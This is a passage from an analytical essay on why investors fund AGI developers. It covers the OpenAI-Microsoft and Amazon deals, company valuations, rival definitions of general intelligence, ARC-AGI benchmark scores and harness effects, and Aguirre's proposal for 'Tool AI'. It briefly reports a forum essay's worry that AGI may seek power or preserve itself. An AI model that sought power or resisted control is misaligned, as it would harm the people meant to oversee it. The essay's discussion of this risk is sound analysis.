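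Microsoft's position in these years fits poorly with the idea that investors in AI companies are simply paying for AGI. Its licence was most valuable if OpenAI built very good systems that nobody could call AGI. Microsoft also had a claim on OpenAI's profits, which AGI might have increased, but until October 2025 it could expect little else from AGI.

### The trade of April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon and issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, the companies amended the agreement. Revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI.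 Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and most other commentators agreed.

Each company's concessions in the October 2025 terms are easier to see when the terms that apply before AGI are separated from those that apply after it.

| Term | October 2025, before AGI | October 2025, after AGI | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive | Through 2032, not exclusive | Through 2032, not exclusive |
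| Sale of access to OpenAI's models through other clouds | Mostly barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| OpenAI's share of revenue to Microsoft | Continues | Ends | Continues through 2030, up to a cap |

Microsoft accepted the licence it would have had after AGI, and in return it kept payments that AGI would have ended. OpenAI could now sell through any cloud without first proving to a panel that it had reached AGI. Each company gave up its preferred outcome, but neither had to worry any longer about when AGI would arrive.

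A dispute over cloud services seems to have prompted the change, rather than sudden progress toward AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that Microsoft thought OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon might break their contract. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on its own cloud, Azure. The same report said that share had been 20 percent.

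Microsoft also had a lot to lose from a long quarrel. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. That share, about $281 billion, was more than 20 times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. One analyst she quotes thought Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI and working more with Anthropic, arguably the new leader.

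### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, of which $15 billion was due at the end of March. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Amazon would pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO). The companies were still negotiating at the time.

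The final contract confirms only part of this. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, says that Amazon can buy the remaining shares whenever it likes. It has to buy them if OpenAI goes public or meets "specified milestones", but Amazon removed their definition from the published copy. The commitment expires at the end of 2028. GeekWire reports that The Verge and others suspected the hidden milestone was AGI.

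In CNBC's interview transcript *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said that because AGI now seemed near, OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. But Altman was describing deals that end at AGI, so his answer does not rule out a milestone that requires Amazon to pay when AGI is reached. Nobody outside the companies can be sure whether the deal has an AGI condition.

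Even if the contract has an AGI condition, that would not show that Amazon is paying only for AGI. A public offering would trigger the same payment, and Amazon can invest without either event. The $35 billion commitment also ends if the two companies' agreement to build products together ends. OpenAI promised to expand its purchases of Amazon's cloud services by $100 billion over eight years, twice Amazon's whole investment. Jassy justified the deal by citing the return he expected and the demand for Amazon's chips.

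### What the companies earn and raise

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 provided the best figures yet on a developer of general-purpose models. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, compared with $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, though part of that went to existing shareholders who sold. Business partners, including Microsoft and Alphabet, invested another $26 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97.

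The figures for OpenAI are less certain because they come from CNBC reports that relied at least partly on unnamed sources. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* relays a CNBC report from the week before Anthropic's offering. OpenAI reportedly raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after hoping for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The $122 billion appears to include Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

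The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's results are from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and OpenAI's are from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The last row divides each valuation by four times the quarter's revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (reported) |
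|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares |
| Valuation | $1.1 trillion at the offering price | $1.25 trillion |
| Valuation as a multiple of yearly revenue | 16 | 31 |

The multiple for Anthropic rises to 22 if the valuation includes shares that it has promised but not yet issued, which bring the valuation to about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but this is a poor measure of its business because about $94 billion of it was an accounting charge. Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and these notes became more expensive for the company as its value rose.

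It is harder to work out how AI investment as a whole divides between general-purpose models and narrow products, because an investor who backs a legal-software company may indirectly be paying Anthropic or OpenAI for the model behind it. OpenAI's two funding rounds and Anthropic's offering add up to about $244 billion in 2026, about ten times the record $23.2 billion that drug discovery start-ups, including Isomorphic Labs, raised that year. Two general-purpose developers can therefore attract far more money than a whole field of narrow ones that investors currently like. The comparison cannot give either side's share of the total, because it leaves out every other narrow field and what large companies spend on their own projects.

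### What the prices assume

Investors may be paying for general-purpose products that customers already buy, in which case the valuations could hold even if AGI is never built. They may also be paying for a chance of AGI, with current products mainly keeping the company in business until then.

Anthropic's sales make the first reading plausible. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over a year. Suppose investors want a mature company to cost no more than 25 times its yearly profit, and that Anthropic will eventually keep a quarter of its revenue as profit. A value of $1.5 trillion then requires $60 billion of profit and $240 billion of revenue, about three and a half times the present rate. That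 is a large increase, but Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter alone. The assumed profit margin is more doubtful than the growth, since Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter.

Investors also responded to ordinary financial news. According to Cyprus Mail, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some figures on its revenue and costs. Those figures should have mattered less if the investors had been thinking mainly about AGI, although weak finances could also reduce a company's chance of building it.

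The spending plans fit the second reading better. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at $900.9 billion, with much of that running to 2045. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. OpenAI is further from covering its costs, with an adjusted operating loss larger than its revenue, yet investors valued it at nearly twice as much per dollar of sales as Anthropic.

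Anthropic has also told investors that it expects much more than better versions of today's products. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. He reports that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic also cites an estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's economic impact through 2031 and suggests that this is probably too low. But a company selling shares has good reason to make its prospects sound very large, and investors can buy the shares without believing all of it. AI that speeds up AI research could also make products cheaper without leading to AGI.

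The vocabulary doesn't show how much investors believed. According to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*, the amended prospectus uses "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably because a presidential order in September 2026 told federal agencies to use the first term instead of the second. An investor could therefore buy shares in a "super intelligence" company while expecting only a good coding assistant.

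Both readings can be true of the same share. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion if it only kept improving its products and $10 trillion if it built AGI, and that investors see a 5 percent chance of AGI. They should value the company at about $1.45 trillion, $1 trillion of it for the products. An investor who expects faster sales growth and sees no chance of AGI could arrive at the same price. A share price combines the two expectations, and neither company sells a separate security that pays out only if AGI arrives.

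Microsoft's revised contract comes closest to separating the return on OpenAI's products from the return on AGI. Microsoft's revenue share pays the same whether or not OpenAI builds AGI, while its shares in OpenAI would gain value if AGI proved profitable. Microsoft chose to keep both, but it insisted on steady payments from the product business even though this meant giving up its exclusive licence. When Altman was asked whether AI companies and their suppliers were merely passing money around, he said that none of it works unless people are willing to pay for the services.

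This dependence means narrow systems could affect AGI funding. If small specialised models cut into the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, investors who had paid for that revenue would value the companies less. Investors who were paying for AGI would stay, but they might not be able to cover such large bills alone. In 2026, Anthropic's revenue was still growing. It grew more slowly than the company's spending on computing, which rose by about 77 percent in the third quarter, according to Protos, but it was large enough to cover that spending.

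## What general intelligence requires: competing definitions and the ARC-AGI tests

When Microsoft and OpenAI removed AGI from their contract, they no longer had to agree on what it meant. But whether narrow systems reduce the demand for AGI still depends on what counts as AGI. Researchers have defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in every possible environment, as efficiency in learning new skills, as the breadth of human ability, or as the capacity to do paid work.

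### Goals in every computable environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a stock market. Their formula is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *Υ*(*π*) is its intelligence. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

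If there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits, their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.5. A generalist that earned 0.7 in all three would score about 0.61, but one that earned 0.5 in all three would score about 0.44, less than the specialist.

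The main objection is that nobody can calculate the real score, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter accepted that the measure needed more work before it could become a practical test. The measure also fits poorly with what buyers want. A program that simulated a hospital would be very long, so the hospital would have almost no weight, while very simple games with no commercial value would count heavily.

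### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it with training data or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero, for instance, reached its superhuman level at chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. His full formula is long, but its core is a ratio:

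generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts a task, and experience is what it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from the practice situations. By this measure, a program that masters an unfamiliar card game in 20 hands is more intelligent than one that needs two million, even if they end up playing equally well.

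AlphaFold 2, with its large training set and built-in knowledge of proteins, would do badly. A thousand equally good narrow systems would do no better, because none of them could learn a new task.

The ratio is very hard to measure for a language model, since nobody can list everything relevant in a training set that includes much of the web. The result also depends on which tasks the tester chooses. Chollet chose the range of human tasks and admitted that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Customers may not care about efficiency, since a biologist who needs a protein structure doesn't mind how many examples the program learned from.

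### Human breadth

Most people who talk about AGI probably mean a machine with a person's range of abilities. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a performance scale and applied it separately to narrow and general systems. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

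Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow. According to Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, they rated the leading language models of the time as Emerging AGI and thought no system in use had reached Competent AGI. But they did not specify how many tasks make up a "wide range", so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about a model's level.

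Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors proposed a more exact standard in 2025, based on a well-educated adult. From a psychological theory of human abilities they took ten and gave each a weight of 10 percent:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

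GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both got zero for storing long-term memories. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores mainly illustrate the method.

The equal weights are hard to justify. A system with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories would score 90 percent, but an employer would have to explain the job to it again every day. For many jobs, that gap would matter more than the other nine abilities combined.

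### Paid work

Nils Nilsson's 2005 proposal is closest to what an employer cares about. He suggested judging progress by the share of paid human work that machines could do. In principle, this is the pay for the jobs that machines can do divided by the pay for all jobs. OpenAI's Charter similarly defines artificial general intelligence in terms of "economically valuable work".

Whether a machine can do a job depends partly on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents working on their own at different parts of the company's research succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of models, 35 percent at launching it, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The agents can do one of these three tasks if the pass mark is 50 percent, and two if it is 30 percent.

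The share can also fall because machines succeed. If software takes over translation and the translators become nurses, translation disappears from total human pay and pay for nursing grows. Machines can do as much as before, but the work they can do now makes up a smaller share of what people earn. Measuring against a fixed list of jobs from 2005 would avoid this, but it would leave out every kind of work people have started doing since.

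### The case against the word "general"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and three co-authors reject all these definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general and that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality.

One scheme sorts definitions of general intelligence along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Legg and Hutter's agent has to do anything at all, while Nilsson's machines have to do the important things that humans do. Chollet's definition concerns learning.

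Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that a definition should describe something feasible, be consistent, and let researchers assess progress towards it. They judge the definitions of Legg and Hutter and of Morris infeasible, because no system with finite resources could perform so well on so many tasks. They judge Chollet's and Hendrycks's inconsistent, because a standard based on human abilities is not truly general. They say progress towards OpenAI's definition can't be assessed, because an evaluator would have to test a system on an ever-growing set of tasks. However, in their table of verdicts they also attribute OpenAI's sentence to Morris and colleagues, and reject it for inconsistency instead.

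The charge of inconsistency is mostly about words. A general practitioner cannot perform brain surgery, but patients understand what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues expected this reply and answered that the wrong word can lead a field to pursue too narrow a goal, such as imitating people. The concern is fair because some of the most valuable systems, including AlphaFold, do things that no person can do. But it is a reason to want more than human breadth.

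### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument for infeasibility mainly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved it for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem, and a similar result holds for learning.

For example, three lamps that can each be on or off have eight possible arrangements. A program sees the first two lamps and has to predict the third. Whatever it sees, exactly two arrangements fit, one with the third lamp on and one with it off. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, every method of prediction, including a coin toss, is right half the time. The theorem extends this to all possible problems, so no method beats any other when results are averaged over them with equal weight.

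The theorem depends on the assumption of equal weight. If the third lamp matched the second 80 percent of the time, a program that copied the second lamp would be right 80 percent of the time. The problems people face are full of such regularities. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, so some agents can score much higher than others. The theorem therefore does not prove their definition infeasible, although *K* is still difficult to calculate.

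The theorem also implies that a protein specialist, averaged over every possible problem, does no better than a generalist or a coin toss. It shows that a learner has to make assumptions about its problems, and that these assumptions will be wrong for some other problems. No system can therefore be best at everything, but AGI in most people's sense only needs to handle the problems that arise in this world.

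Goldfeder and colleagues also put the point in terms of energy, though this is a separate argument. If a developer spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. If they draw on the same knowledge, a developer can train one model on it and reuse that model for each task, as companies do with foundation models. A company that spent its whole budget on one task might still beat the shared model at that task, but it would have nothing left for the others.

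### Their case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues' other arguments do not depend on the theorem. In biology, a species that can live in many places rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. In markets, customers do not adopt systems that are too expensive or too inaccurate for the job. In machine learning, training a model on one task can make it worse at another, which is called negative transfer. Planning across arbitrary situations can also become hopelessly slow, a difficulty Lighthill described in 1973. A specialized system can avoid this by limiting the situations it has to handle.

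Their best example is AlphaFold. They think an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would be unlikely to fold proteins as well as a specialist. They also accept Sutton's "bitter lesson" and expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good system, but they think the system itself will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

However, they make an exception for a general system that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each request to a different part of its network. Many large language models already work this way, and a buyer still gets one product that does many things. With this exception, the argument is about how to engineer a general-purpose system and hardly addresses whether anyone should want one.

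Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. To reach it, they favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build an internal model of the world, an approach LeCun has long promoted. They also expect the most adaptable systems to combine several kinds of model.

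Despite their paper's title, Goldfeder and colleagues set a more ambitious target than most definitions of AGI do. A company that built a system able to learn any human job and then outdo people at it would surely announce that it had AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, so an evaluator would not know which tasks outside the human range to test.

### Hassabis's reply

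Demis Hassabis had publicly answered LeCun in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. He argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. He reasoned that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, so brains are "in fact extremely general". Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

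Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of generality. Even if a brain could in principle learn anything, its memory, time and attention are limited, and it can handle only a minute fraction of possible problems. For example, they say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, seems brilliant because people compare him with other people, but he is weak compared with a chess program that is not especially hard to write.

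Carlsen's results against computers show that humans are not the best at everything, but Hassabis did not claim they were. His defence, however, depends on unlimited time and memory, and no customer will wait indefinitely. Businesses care about something in between, namely how many of their tasks a system can learn at a reasonable cost, and neither side offered a measure of that.

### Whether AGI is already here

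In *Nature* in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They thought general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, and that the best language models had both. No individual person is perfect or able to do everything, so they considered it unreasonable to demand more of a machine. A physicist who speaks no Mandarin, for example, is still generally intelligent.

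Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates the arrival of AGI even earlier. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports Agüera y Arcas's view that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He credits their generality to training on text prediction, which requires broad knowledge of the world. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things their developers had not directly trained them to do.

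Goldfeder and colleagues object that language alone is not enough. They cite Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. People do this easily because they adapt to places they have never seen. AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. His objection is close to Chollet's because it concerns how much experience the system needed rather than what it can do.

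### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet created a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid. For example, the first grids might contain several blue outlines, and the second grids might show the same outlines with every closed shape filled in yellow.

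Chollet limited the knowledge that the ARC puzzles require to basics such as objects, symmetry and counting, so that people and machines would start with similar priors. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps little. Each puzzle also gives only a few examples of its rule, so a program cannot learn the rule from large amounts of data.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly raised scores. They rose in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. The foundation, which Chollet had co-founded to run the tests, introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format was the same, but the puzzles required several steps or combinations of rules. A typical puzzle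 took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version.

AI models soon scored well on this version too. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the first version and 90.4 percent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation suspected that some of this progress came from training on very similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers by computer, then train on millions of the correct solutions. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think by giving it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Its training had evidently included ARC data, though this doesn't show how much the data had helped.

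### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few actions, such as pressing a direction key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

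The foundation measures efficiency by counting actions. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a limited bonus for beating the human. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that completes the first three as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 40 percent.

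The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two completed every level. The human figure therefore combines the best results of many people, and does not mean that an average person would solve every game. Each AI has to attempt all of the games itself.

No leading model reached 1 percent at launch. Scores then rose very quickly, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, from 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the later scores. The December figures come only from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a short news report.

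| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | no score |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | no score |

### One model, two scores

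A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The standard harness, which is the same for every company, discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness keeps that reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider's.

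Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With its reasoning setting turned off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness, well above its best result in the standard one. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens in OpenAI's. In the standard harness, Astra presumably had to spend much of its effort repeating reasoning it had already done.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar gains for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, responded that general settings available to all of a company's customers are fair, but software designed for the benchmark is not. The foundation had good reason to exclude such software. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the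 public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

The standard harness is the better way to compare companies, and the foundation believes a future AGI should succeed in it. But human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and the products customers buy also retain their earlier reasoning, so 99.9 percent is the more relevant score for estimating what Astra can do for a customer. Many news reports compared that score with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol got in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison greatly exaggerates the progress between the two models.

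In the provider's harness at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96 percent of levels. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human can. Astra met that standard on these games if efficiency is measured in actions, but it cost roughly 20 times as much as a person.

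ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Training on similar games may also explain part of the improvement across models. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. It improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

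Competitors have also shown that a system prepared for the test can do well without being a large general-purpose product. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), it ran on open-source AI without internet access. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, less than a six-hundredth the size of BloombergGPT, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. Once a test of generality has a fixed format, engineers can build a narrow system to pass it.

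The foundation expects this. It says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it replaces each version once machines catch up. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas. A poor score on such a test is good evidence that a system lacks some human ability, but a perfect score may only mean that the foundation needs a harder test.

### What each definition leaves to want

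If Agüera y Arcas is right, AGI has existed since at least 2023, so nobody needs a motive to build it. Yet investors put far more money into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 than before. They must want something beyond generality in his sense, such as greater reliability, more skill or lower prices, and narrow systems can compete on all of these.

Defining general intelligence by the breadth of human abilities leaves more room for disagreement. A company could in principle get full marks on Hendrycks's ten abilities by connecting ten specialised systems and sending each request to the right one. A philosopher or a contract lawyer would care whether that counted as one intelligence, but someone who only wanted the answers would care much less.

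If AGI means the ability to do all paid work, a set of narrow systems that together cover every job would count as AGI. A funder who wanted AGI to do that work would then have no reason to build a general system, unless a single system could do the same work more cheaply. Each new narrow system that works brings that point closer, as long as the list of jobs stays the same.

If AGI means a system that learns new tasks quickly, even a large number of narrow systems would not remove the motive to build it. The strength of that motive depends on how fast work changes. If 5 percent of paid work is new each year and a narrow system takes two years to build, then about 10 percent of paid work has no system to do it at any time. A general learner that needed a month for each new task would leave only about 0.4 percent uncovered. In an economy with $10 trillion a year in wages, the difference is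 about $960 billion of work a year.

Faster ways of building narrow systems would reduce that figure, but better narrow systems for existing jobs would not. If developers could build a narrow system for a new task in three months instead of two years, the general learner's advantage would shrink to about $83 billion of work a year. But a service that could produce a working system for any new task in three months would already do much of what Chollet meant by general intelligence.

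## Proposals to build specialised systems in place of AGI

A general learner would keep some advantage over even a very large collection of narrow systems, but several writers and one very large company think people should do without it, at least for now. Their proposals tend to mix the claim that society could get most of the benefits of AI without AGI with the claim that companies will therefore stop wanting to build it.

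The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because a company weighs its own gains and not society's. Suppose specialised systems could deliver 95 percent of the income that AGI would add to the world, and the remaining 5 percent were worth $1 trillion a year. Society might sensibly give up that $1 trillion to avoid a catastrophe. But a company that expected to collect a tenth of it would still stand to gain $100 billion a year from AGI.

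The forum essay that imagines an amazing future without AGI makes only the claim about society. Its author expects AGI above a certain level of ability to do far more harm than good, because nobody knows how to give it goals that are good for people. The author also argues that a program like AlphaFold will never seek power or try to preserve itself, because it needs no model of a world that includes itself.

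The essay supports a moratorium on AGI rather than relying on companies to see this for themselves. It calls the six-month pause demanded in a well-known open letter far too short. It does not say who would pay for the narrow systems. It also warns that many narrow systems working together might form something like an AGI, so someone would have to monitor how people combined them.

In response to the essay on LessWrong, a sympathetic commenter compared AGI to stem cells, which can turn into any tissue but are especially likely to become cancerous. The body keeps only about 200,000 of them among its more than 30 trillion cells. The comparison also weakens the essay's case, because the body makes its specialised cells from unspecialised ones. AI developers now often make specialised products in a similar way, by adapting general-purpose models, which is a problem for every proposal to build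 specialised systems in place of AGI.

### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre relies on law more openly than the others. He thinks that companies want AGI because replacing workers would give them a share of the world's $100 trillion yearly output, and that states want it for military advantage. Since better tools would remove neither motive, he wants governments to stop AGI until developers can show that they control it.

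He defines AGI by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many steps without much supervision, as a self-driving car does. Generality is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not specifically trained for, and his example is GPT-4. Intelligence is expert-level performance, as in AlphaFold. A system with one or two of these properties would face moderate regulation. The developer of a system with all three would need approval before training it, and would then have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an agreed level.

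Aguirre would also cap the computing power used for any AI system. The cap on training would start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than anyone had used when he wrote in March 2025. The cap on running a system would start at 10²⁰ operations a second, or very roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and they could design the chips to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission. The United States would begin by asking companies to pause larger training runs, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. American restraint would therefore depend on what rivals do, which research using race models suggests is important.

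Aguirre also wants anyone who builds a system with all three properties to be liable for the harm it causes, even if they are not at fault. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that the system is small, weak, narrow, unable to act by itself, or reliably safe.

Liability alone might not deter a company from building AGI. Suppose AGI would earn a company $100 billion but had a 1 percent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not build AGI. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion and it would go ahead. Aguirre partly allows for this by adding personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence, court orders to stop dangerous work, and the caps on computing power.

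He wants "Tool AI" in place of AGI, though it would not have to be narrow. It could include a general system that answers questions but cannot act, or a general-purpose model that a developer trains very heavily on a few kinds of task. He expects companies to pay for most of this, because once they could no longer make models bigger, they would spend the money on making smaller ones better and more specialised. Governments would fund secure software and AI tools for science.

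Aguirre thinks society "may lose surprisingly little" by building specialised systems instead of AGI. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, so it needs AI that helps them rather than replaces them. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real loss. RAND's comparison of Tool World and Agent World suggests a much bigger loss, although it assumed that the tools would do very little.

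His tools would also be only one property short of AGI. In a note, he concedes that pushing one property very hard tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If Gwern is right that customers want software to act for them, the problem is worse, because there would be steady demand for autonomy.

### Slower is not the same as narrower

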